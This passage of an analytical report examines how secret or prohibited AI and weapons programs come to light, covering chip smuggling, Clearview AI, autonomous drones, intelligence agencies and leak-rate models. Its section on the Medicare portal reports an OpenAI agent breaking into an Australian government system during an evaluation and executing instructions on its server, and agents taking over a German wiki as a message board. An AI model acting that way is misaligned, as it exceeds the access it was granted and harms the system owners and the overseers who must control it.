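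Two disputed cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged chips in the first method. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so might be in China or somewhere nobody checked, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China. The second method depends less on these cases, so the broad conclusion would probably still hold if one of them proved unfounded, but the exact figure could change a lot.

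The second method is possible because dealers in China advertise. Selling these chips isn't illegal there, so the trade is fairly open, though it is secret outside the country. Reporters for American newspapers found dozens of dealers in 2024.

Estimates of smuggling also leave out chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Current American rules generally let a Chinese developer rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data center, with some restrictions on the customer and the purpose. Senators have complained about this, but a firm that keeps such a contract quiet may not be doing anything illegal.

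### Huang's testimony

For years the industry played down chip smuggling. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

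Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted its products or broken export rules. He said Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed, which had blocked some inspections, but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 24, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

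Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe she was a spy.

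Nvidia had an obvious interest in doubting the reports, since proof of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales. That gave it a motive to look less hard, but doesn't show that anyone at Nvidia knew where the missing chips went. Huang's admission that smuggling occurred is persuasive because it went against his company's interest, but he didn't estimate the scale of the smuggling or say that DeepSeek was involved.

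### What an illegal chip proves

A smuggled chip is evidence that someone broke a trade rule and hid it. It says very little about what the chip computes. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a companion fact sheet, lists the purposes that some of the buyers declared:

- A Peking University hospital project bought networking equipment for medical AI.
- A state telecommunications institute bought four A100 chips for a communications management platform.
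- Shanghai Maritime University sought chips for the remote control of a container terminal, though it had not yet awarded the contract.
- Minzu University of China, which specializes in the study of ethnic minorities, bought a face-recognition server for "smart" classrooms.

Only the last of these comes close to any of the six prohibited uses, and the EU would probably not ban it outright even if a European university did the same. C4ADS notes that the Chinese authorities have used face recognition against ethnic minorities, which is a good reason to ask how the university uses its server. The declared purposes may also be incomplete, since a buyer could describe a military project as something more mundane.

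Purchasing records are somewhat better evidence. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 records of Chinese military and government purchases and traced advanced Nvidia chips to army units and defense universities years after the controls began. This makes military use very likely, but it doesn't establish whether the chips run a targeting system or a translation service.

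Trade rules also change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a use is, and a president can relax them quickly, so they fall well short of red lines. On the day in December 2025 when the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of the two chips that the network had smuggled. His announcement overshadowed the case, according to The Wire China.

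It is just as easy to mistake legal hardware for evidence of a legal purpose. An organization could use Huawei chips or legally imported older ones to train a system for rating citizens, and customs officers would find no violation. Chip investigators can expose firms that hide their hardware, but not firms that use legal hardware for a forbidden purpose.

### When the product is the secret

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, collected billions of photographs of faces from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back matching photographs with links to where they had appeared. For its first years, Clearview sold this service almost entirely out of public view. Its website gave a false address, and the only employee listed on LinkedIn was its chief executive, under a pseudonym.

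In 2019 the transparency campaigner Freddy Martinez asked American police departments for records about face recognition. Atlanta's records included a legal memo that Clearview had given to police to reassure them. Martinez passed the documents to the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, who published her investigation in January 2020. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview in the previous year. A few weeks later BuzzFeed News obtained a leaked list of more than 2,200 organizations that had used it, including large retailers. The exposure lag was a little over two years, close to that of He Jiankui's trial.

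European data protection authorities then fined the company under privacy law:

| Date | Country | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Italy | €20 million |
| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million |
| October 2022 | France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million |

Fines against Clearview AI by EU regulators come to nearly €96 million. Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU, and regulators have struggled to collect. Britain's regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022 and has been in court over its jurisdiction ever since. In the United States, a 2022 settlement in Illinois barred the company from selling most private businesses access to its database, but police could go on using it.

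Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has also banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or security camera footage. The ban might deter a European company, but it changes little for Clearview, which already ignores European fines. After 2020 Clearview stopped hiding and began to advertise, including its work for Ukraine. It had already been exposed, so secrecy no longer protected it, and American police were still willing to buy.

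Emotion recognition is easier to hide because it can run on recordings a company makes anyway. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, then about €650,000, for using AI to rate the emotions of people in recorded customer-service calls. Customers knew the bank was recording them but not that it was analyzing their emotions. The EU AI Act's ban would cover only part of such a system, since it protects employees and students but not customers.

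Spyware companies, by contrast, keep quiet because their customers demand it. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that can take over a phone and copy its contents. It describes Pegasus as a tool for catching terrorists and criminals but generally refuses to name its customers. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that NSO's software had been used to attack about 1,400 of its users, and it sued. A California jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. Pegasus doesn't depend on AI, which becomes important later, when an agency wants to sort the copied data. A spyware contract is therefore at most a hint that the customer may also be buying AI tools to do this.

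### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

The leading American laboratories publicize their models' abilities but have less reason to disclose what goes wrong in testing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the company did not tell the government until September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

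OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The second delay is harder to excuse, since by then OpenAI knew which system its agent had entered. The government was also slow. Staff found the email a day later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

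Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations two weeks after the email and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI first said publicly that its models had been looking for answers about Australia during an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend." It said they had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) quotes both statements and treats Albanese's further claim, that the agent had written files to an internal server, as unproven. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia more than it told the public. In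 an email that ABC News later obtained, the company admitted that the model could make the server carry out instructions and had created "a small test file."

On September 29 OpenAI apologized for the incident and its response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the breach happened while it was training an internal model that lacked the safeguards on its public products. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee. OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that the agent saw personal records.

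Another incident that month makes the delay look less like an oversight. OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On September 5 it said that more transparency was needed about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026), and five days later it emailed Services Australia. The press coverage may have led OpenAI to send the email sooner, or the company may only then have finished checking its findings.

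OpenAI did not intend the break-in, so this was not a case of a company concealing a planned prohibited use. Australian hacking offenses also generally require intent, and the country had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government hopes to introduce one in 2027. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and Albanese later called the company constructive and open. The agency appears to have learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI's email, nearly three months after the agent got in.

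## When the wish for publicity exposes a secret program

Most organizations with a forbidden or embarrassing AI program have nothing to gain from publicizing it, so their own wish for attention rarely exposes them. OpenAI, for example, had no incentive to publicize its agent's break-in at Medicare. Weapons meant to deter are a partial exception because adversaries have to know about them, but governments tend to show the machine and keep quiet about how it chooses targets.

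People around a secret program expose more of it than the organization that owns the secret, because they gain from the publicity while the organization bears most of the loss. A contractor may want customers, an official may want credit for an operation, and a company that sells AI models may want to be known for catching hackers.

### Drones on parade

North Korea held a drone exhibition at a beach resort on October 29, 2026, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). South Korea's government described it as the North's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones. State media published photographs of racks of small attack drones similar to the American Switchblade 600. Mock targets resembled South Korean howitzers and American Abrams tanks. Kim Jong Un said that using advanced AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority. He had said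 much the same in September 2025, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026).

Foreign analysts could see whom North Korea wants to threaten and roughly what it would use, but not whether the drones pick targets without an operator. State media did not specify the steps Kim announced for expanding the program, and independent journalists had no access.

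Film of a successful strike doesn't show whether AI flew the drone. In September 2025 North Korea released its first unblurred footage of its drones hitting mock American vehicles, but a drone under remote control can hit a stationary vehicle too. In The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*, Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation says it is unclear how much people, rather than AI, controlled the drones, and that a mixture is quite possible. He also points out that sanctions cover much of the electronics such drones need.

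China's military parade of September 3, 2025, reached a much larger audience. The army had labeled many weapons so that viewers could read their names on camera, according to Bloomberg's *Here's the Military Hardware China Showed off at Xi's Parade* (2025). The display included large unmanned submarines and a doglike robot riding on a vehicle. Exner's *Parsing China's Military Parade* describes the parade as an effort to intimidate adversaries, impress friendly governments, justify the Communist Party's policies at home and perhaps sell arms. Some of the weapons still seemed to be in development.

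The parade gave foreign specialists new information. An analyst at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies had predicted that one stealth drone, the FH-97A, would appear, and saw a redesigned one instead, according to a paper from the institute. But the analyst saw only the airframe, which doesn't show whether a person or software decides to fire.

In March 2026 Chinese state television went further and broadcast the first full demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from a truck. CETC, a state-owned defense electronics company, warned in September that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. Television viewers can't judge planning and decision-making, which CETC listed among the abilities that matter (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

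In October, foreign delegates at a counterterrorism forum in China saw robot dogs carrying firearms. Fan and Sun (2026), in *GT on the Spot*, write that security forces were already using some of the systems on show. This comes closer to a red line than anything in the parade, but a person might still aim and fire the guns. The report appeared in a state newspaper and emphasizes the delegates' praise.

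### The Pentagon's new command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He was addressing Congress as well as audiences abroad, because he wants Congress to pass legislation for the command, and legislators are unlikely to give it new powers if they don't know it exists.

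Hegseth disclosed the organization in some detail. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the target date of October 1, 2027, the names of the two people who would run the preparatory team, and plans for a four-star commander and new military careers in robotics. Hegseth cited Ukraine as proof that an army needs to adapt quickly, not that one type of drone wins wars.

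The announcement did not identify a weapon that chooses its own targets, or disclose whether any had passed the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires. The command's name is a poor guide to whether it has such weapons, because the military's drone programs include many aircraft that people fly by remote control. Vincent later obtained a one-page internal memo that describes the mission as building cheap unmanned forces in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. That description doesn't mention human judgment.

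The announcement revealed a large investment in a category of weapon but no prohibited use. It makes the discovery of a secret autonomous weapon slightly less surprising, though a command that bought only remote-controlled drones would have generated the same headlines.

### Spy chiefs in public

Heads of intelligence agencies praise their own AI in vaguer terms. Richard Moore, then chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in a speech in Prague in July 2023 that his staff combined AI with bulk data to find and disrupt weapons shipments to Russia. He also used the speech to invite Russians to spy for Britain.

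In September 2024, Moore and William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote a joint article for the Financial Times. They said their agencies used generative AI to summarize material, suggest ideas and find important information in very large amounts of data, and were also training AI to test the security of their own operations.

Both agencies need recruits and technology companies willing to work with them, and officials in Moscow may worry more about informers if they think MI6 has better tools. These are plausible motives for speaking, but neither man stated them explicitly.

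The most revealing phrase is "bulk data", because an agency that applies AI to bulk data is probably analyzing records of people it has no reason to suspect. That would be mass surveillance under two of the three definitions in the earlier table. But Moore's example was arms shipments, a use of AI that few listeners would object to. He did not say whose records the data contained, or how many innocent people the software had flagged. Listeners learned that MI6 had the capability but could not tell whether any particular use of it was unlawful.

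### The strike Russia didn't announce

Russian officials also talk about AI in their drones. On June 29, 2026, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov told war correspondents that Russian drones used AI to lock on to targets and navigate, according to Vedomosti's *Belousov* (2026). The same day, Sputnik's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026) reported his claim that drone troops were three times as effective as ordinary ones. Target lock-on was already common on both sides of the war, so he revealed little.

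On July 6, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that the drone had chosen its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation that made their findings public on August 24. Despite the title of *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) says only that this may be the first such Russian case.

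The specialists had four main reasons:

- Drones of this type, called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals back to base.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones.
- Software that tells the computer which objects to look for was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

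The first three points come from a summary of the Times report, Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026). They are better evidence than the captured V2U provided, because a drone without a radio link can't get a person's approval before it attacks. Someone could still have chosen this drone's target by loading a location or picture before launch, though the recognition software makes that less likely. But nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has a stake in the matter. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the Nvidia computer isn't for sale in Russia but can be bought through resale markets.

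The strike, rather than a boast from Moscow, exposed this weapon by putting the evidence in Ukrainian hands. The public learned of it 49 days after the strike. The drone was secret for longer than that, by an unknown amount, because its developers must have tested it first.

Then, on September 4, the Russian state outlet RT took the credit in a Russian-language article, *Russia Has Used Such Technologies for a Long Time* (Skubey, 2026). The article quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who had examined data from downed drones. Beskrestnov found categories such as "tank," "car" and "locomotive," and said that Russian systems could recognize a soldier by the weapon he carried. RT's experts called Russia's results outstanding.

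Beskrestnov also said that most of the data on the drones was encrypted, so the Russian military evidently still wanted to hide how they worked. RT could praise the drones without revealing this, because it only repeated what Ukraine already knew. Clearview AI likewise advertised after its exposure, when its existence was no longer secret.

Beskrestnov also had a motive, since officials who say their country has fallen behind are often asking for money. His description of the technology may still be accurate, but RT quoting it does not independently confirm it.

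### Contractors and the Kargu-2

An army may want to keep a useful weapon secret, while the company that made it wants to sell it to other armies. Buyers are more interested in weapons that have worked in war, so manufacturers advertise theirs as "battle-tested" or "combat-proven." In July 2025, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, invited foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. Autonomy is a selling point wherever the enemy jams radio links.

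Contractors can also influence the displays. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, was a guest at Hegseth's speech. In it, Hegseth named Luckey, Elon Musk and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich as co-directors of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare.

The best-known case of contractor marketing concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. STM, the state-controlled company that makes it, advertised built-in image processing and machine learning for attacking fixed or moving targets. In March 2021, the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the UN-recognized government had used drones, including the Kargu-2, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find'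 capability."

Journalists noticed the passage in late May, and many reported that a machine might have hunted down people on its own for the first time. The panel had described what the weapon could do, but it had not shown that an operator used the autonomous mode in a particular attack, or that anyone died in such an attack.

STM's chief executive then told the newspaper Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. The company had reason to promote the drone's independence earlier, but by then it had reason to play down the story. Both accounts could be partly true if the drone had more than one mode.

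The panel's firmer finding was that the drone's transfer to Libya broke the arms embargo. Investigators established this from the weapon's presence in the country, and would not have learned it from STM's advertising. But the advertising probably shaped how people interpreted the wreckage. A claim meant to impress customers became part of the case that Libya had seen an autonomous attack, while the documented embargo breach received much less attention.

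The wish for publicity seldom exposes surveillance programs. The main exception is marketing by surveillance companies, which need customers. In November 2019, IPVM, an American video surveillance trade publication, found that the Chinese camera maker Hikvision was advertising a camera that could identify people as Uyghur or Han. Hikvision removed the page after IPVM asked about it. The advertisement showed that police could buy automated ethnic profiling, but not which forces had bought it or what they did to the people it flagged. Intelligence agencies that build their own tools do not publish sales pages for them.

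### Officials who want credit

An official can boast about a secret operation anonymously. On November 27, 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist whom Israel regarded as the father of Iran's nuclear weapons program. Iranian officials said that a remote-controlled gun had shot him, and many people outside Iran found this hard to believe.

In September 2021, the New York Times largely confirmed it, citing interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials. A machine gun mounted in a parked pickup truck had fired 15 bullets in under a minute, while its operator sat in another country more than 1,000 miles away. The signal took 1.6 seconds to travel to the operator and back. Software described as AI corrected for that delay, the shaking of the gun and the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car.

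The officials' motives are unknown, but they may have spoken out of pride or to frighten other Iranian scientists. The account gave Israel some deterrence, and the government kept its deniability because it has not acknowledged the killing. The account also showed that the gun was not an autonomous weapon, since a person picked the target and pulled the trigger.

Officials seldom volunteer the details of an operation that failed. If the software had steered the bullets into a bystander, the officials who told the Times how accurate it was would have had a strong reason to say nothing. When officials anonymously take credit for secret AI, outsiders therefore hear mostly about its successes, which probably makes it look more precise than it is.

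### Companies that catch hackers

Spies who want to keep reading a ministry's email usually keep their access secret, but some state hackers want attention, especially when they aim to frighten people. Handala, a hacking group that security researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, publishes material it says it stole from Israeli targets. Even as it seeks publicity, it conceals the government's role by posing as an independent activist group.

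The companies whose models the hackers use have a stronger reason to publicize the hacking. When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google publishes a report on state hackers it has caught, it gives customers evidence that it watches for misuse and shows regulators that it polices itself. A report about Chinese hackers also supports the case for export controls, which Anthropic favors and which would weaken its Chinese competitors. Disclosure harms the hackers more than the company, since the company has already closed their accounts.

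This has exposed operations that no government involved wanted to discuss, including the Chinese and Russian espionage campaigns described earlier. But the wish for publicity also affects which cases companies report. In every report, a company admits that its own product helped the hackers, which looks much better if the company stopped them. A developer that discovered a year too late that a foreign army had used its model to steal a ministry's data would get little credit for disclosing it. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about its own agent, which suggests how companies may behave when the story is less flattering, although that case involved no state hackers.

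Chipmakers have roughly the opposite incentive, because Nvidia could lose a large market if it exposed smuggling, whereas Anthropic loses a small customer when it exposes a hacker. Smugglers advertise only inside China. As a result, almost nobody who knows about an illegal supply route has a publicity motive for describing it to American officials.

### Boasts that don't hold up

People who look for hidden programs can also believe claims too readily. In January 2023, Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency who was then leading a group of military advisers, told state media that Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle, carried an electronic catalogue of targets and could automatically recognize and destroy American Abrams and German Leopard tanks. Ukraine first received both types of tank later that year, but no evidence appears to have emerged that a Marker ever found and destroyed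 one by itself.

An earlier Russian robot gave reason to doubt Rogozin's claim. In May 2018 Russia paraded the Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle, through Red Square and said it had tested the vehicle in Syria. Within weeks a Russian military researcher reported that operators had repeatedly lost contact with it, twice for as long as an hour and a half. They had to stay within a few hundred meters of it, and its gun was unreliable while the vehicle was moving. The correction came from the same military that had staged the parade, at a specialist conference that few foreign reporters attended.

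North Korea overstates what its drones can do, and analysts can partly check its claims with satellite images. Two of its largest models copy the shape of the American Global Hawk and Reaper. CSIS's *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon*, an analysis of an image from February 2026, judges that they don't carry comparable advanced equipment. Claims about AI are much harder to check. A hidden pilot can make a remote-controlled drone appear autonomous during a demonstration, much as American test directors once arranged a missile interception to look better than it was.

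When a sanctioned state says that its drones have AI, the statement is good evidence that it wants such drones but weak evidence that they work. North Korea may improve quickly, though. RUSI, a London defense institute, reports that Russia is helping North Korea produce attack drones of the type Russia uses in Ukraine, and Russian engineers now appear to have a drone that needs no operator.

Belousov's remarks in June, a week before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, could have led to the opposite error. An observer who took them as a full account of Russian drones would have concluded that people still chose the targets. Governments thus have reason to exaggerate autonomy when they want to frighten an enemy, and to understate it when they want to avoid blame for civilian deaths or keep an enemy from adapting.

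### Who wants attention, and what it exposes

Weapons get the most publicity, but Hikvision's advertisement and the AI companies' reports also exposed surveillance and hacking. In both cases a company wanted the attention and no intelligence agency did. Illegal supply is the best protected of the three, since sellers and buyers both want to hide it from American officials.

| Actor | Publicity motive | What it reveals | What it misses |
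|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean and Chinese armed forces | Deterrence, prestige at home, possible arms sales | Airframes, intended enemies, an interest in AI | Whether software chooses the targets, and where restricted parts come from |
| Russian officials and state media | Morale, and credit once the enemy has exposed a weapon | Target lock-on and navigation | The July 2026 strike, until Ukraine examined the wreckage |
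| The Pentagon | Support from Congress, recruits, deterrence | A new command, its leaders and its timetable | Any autonomous weapon that has passed review |
| CIA and MI6 chiefs | Recruits, technology suppliers, possibly deterrence | That the agencies apply AI to very large amounts of data | Whose data it is, and how often the software is wrong |
| Weapon and camera makers | Sales | Features, including some that cross proposed red lines | How customers use the product, and whether the features work |
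| Anonymous officials | Credit, deterrence without admission | Successful operations, often after the method has done its work | Failures and operations still under way |
| AI model developers | Customers' trust, influence on policy | State hackers who used their models | Work on other models, and their own government's secret uses |
| Chip smugglers | Customers inside China | That restricted chips are for sale | The route into China and most final users |

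## Leaks, lawsuits and rival intelligence

Smugglers, spies and weapon designers mostly avoid attention, so their secrets usually come out when an employee talks to a reporter, a court makes an agency release documents, or a rival government finds the program. This has taken anywhere from six months to nearly two decades. It tends to happen soonest when people who dislike the work can say so without going to prison.

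### Defectors, leakers and objectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and set up Biopreparat about a year later. Officially, it was a civilian body that developed medicines and vaccines, but it also worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons, in breach of the convention. Ken Alibek, its former second-in-command, wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people.

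Western governments had a warning about the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. Firm evidence of the program came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris.

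Britain and the United States then kept the secret too. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, apparently because they did not want to weaken him. The public had no confirmation until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an offensive program. Alibek defected to the United States the same year.

Rival agencies often keep what they learn secret, because publishing it can expose a source. For several years, American intelligence watched Iran build a uranium enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed the plant publicly in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told international inspectors about it.

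American officials revealed to the press that President George W. Bush had authorized the NSA in October 2001 to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who suspected the program was illegal, called the New York Times from a pay phone in 2004. Other officials troubled by the program also gave the paper information. The Times held the story for about a year at the government's request and published it in December 2005, partly because one of its reporters, James Risen, was about to reveal the program in a book.

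In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters thousands of documents. They revealed PRISM, which since 2007 had collected emails and other data from companies such as Microsoft and Google, and proved that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. USA Today had reported the phone program in 2006, but officials would not confirm it. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, denied it when questioned by Senator Wyden, who knew the program existed but could not say so in public.

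The Pentagon openly started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google joined that September through a subcontract and did not announce it. In emails that the New York Times later obtained, one of Google's senior AI scientists told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI." Employees found out through internal discussions, and Gizmodo, a technology news site, published the story in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, about a dozen resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

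| Program | Start | Size | Who exposed it | Exposure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | About 1973 | More than 30,000 staff | Two senior scientists who defected | 16 years for Western governments, 19 for the public |
| NSA wiretapping without warrants | October 2001 | About 3,000 people with clearance by early 2007 | Officials who talked to the New York Times | 4 years |
| PRISM | 2007 | Unknown, in an agency of about 30,000 | A contractor with access to the documents | Almost 6 years |
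| Google's part in Project Maven | September 2017 | A small team, on a contract worth at least $9 million | Google employees | Less than 6 months |

The lags before disclosure track the risks of talking fairly closely. Pasechnik had to leave his country, and Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act. Google's staff risked their jobs. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* reports that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. It adds that Snowden lost a lot but turned out to gain more. This is a weak explanation, because the only evidence that he gained enough is that he leaked. The losses are easier to judge in advance, and they are much greater for someone with a security clearance than for a software engineer with an internal mailing list.

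The protest at Google would be harder to repeat today. The company has since dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and agreed to put its models on classified networks, where engineers can't discuss their work with colleagues. Staff at other companies still object. An OpenAI robotics manager resigned over the company's Pentagon deal in March 2026, according to an AFP story in SpaceWar (2026), but the deal was already public.

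### How often a secret leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that supposed plots, such as a faked moon landing, would involve too many people to stay secret for long. His model can also be used to estimate q, the chance of exposure in the inequality set out earlier.

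Suppose that N people know a secret, that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any year, and that one leak is enough to end it. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly chance of a leak is

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is about 4 in a million. For 1,000 people, the formula gives a 0.4 percent chance of exposure each year. Grimes treats this as a constant rate h, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), or about 4 percent over ten years. For 30,000 people, the yearly chance is nearly 12 percent, and the chance of exposure reaches 50 percent after six years.

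Grimes's result for 30,000 people follows directly from the assumptions he used to estimate p. He assumed that PRISM's exposure had become at least 50 percent likely by the time it happened, after six years, and that any of the NSA's roughly 30,000 employees could have leaked it. These assumptions give a p of 4.09 in a million. Far fewer people knew about PRISM, and if 1,000 did, the same calculation gives a rate 30 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose the large headcount to make the conspirators look as discreet as possible.

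The other two cases behind the estimate are the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI. Tuskegee gives almost the same rate as PRISM, but the FBI case gives 245 in a million. At that rate, a secret kept by 1,000 people would have an 89 percent chance of exposure within ten years, compared with 4 percent at the lower rate.

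The original paper also made a mathematical mistake by putting a changing leak rate, for groups that shrink as members die, into a formula that works only for a constant one. One curve showed the chance of exposure rising to 38 percent after 29 years and then falling, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, written three days after publication by a reader who signed as nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life.

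Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula that March. The results for groups of constant size, including the figures above, did not change, but those for groups whose members die over time did. In the first version, about 650 people could hide a single event with no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure. Under the corrected formula, about 1,300 people could, but only for ten years. Grimes used the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), but kept the old leak rate.

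The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the mistake, because all three secrets got out and so the rate comes only from failures. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to the reasoning of someone who thinks all toupees look bad because he has never noticed a good one. Grimes concedes that the rate may be too high for this reason, but argues that the generous headcounts make up for it.

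Grimes's estimate of the leak rate may be too high if similar programs have stayed secret. Suppose there had been ten programs like PRISM, each with 30,000 people, and only one had leaked within six years. The rate would then be about 0.6 in a million per person per year, a seventh of Grimes's estimate, and a program of 30,000 people would take about 39 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure. Nobody knows how many such programs there are, so nobody can calculate the correction.

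The table applies Grimes's lowest rate to four other secrets.

| Secret | People who might have leaked it | Years | Chance of a leak by then | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA wiretapping without warrants | 3,000 | 4 | 5% | It leaked |
| Google's part in Maven, counting every employee | 80,000 | 0.5 | 13% | It leaked |
| Britain's wartime codebreaking, after 1945 | 9,000 | 29 | 65% | It held until the government allowed publication |
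| Biopreparat | 30,000 | 16 | 84% | Pasechnik defected |

Four famous cases can't measure the leak rate any better than Grimes's three, but they suggest that the number of people involved is a poor guide by itself to whether a secret will leak. British codebreakers were proud of their work, while the people who exposed the NSA and Google thought the work was wrong. Some Soviet scientists believed their research was defensive, so they had nothing to leak.

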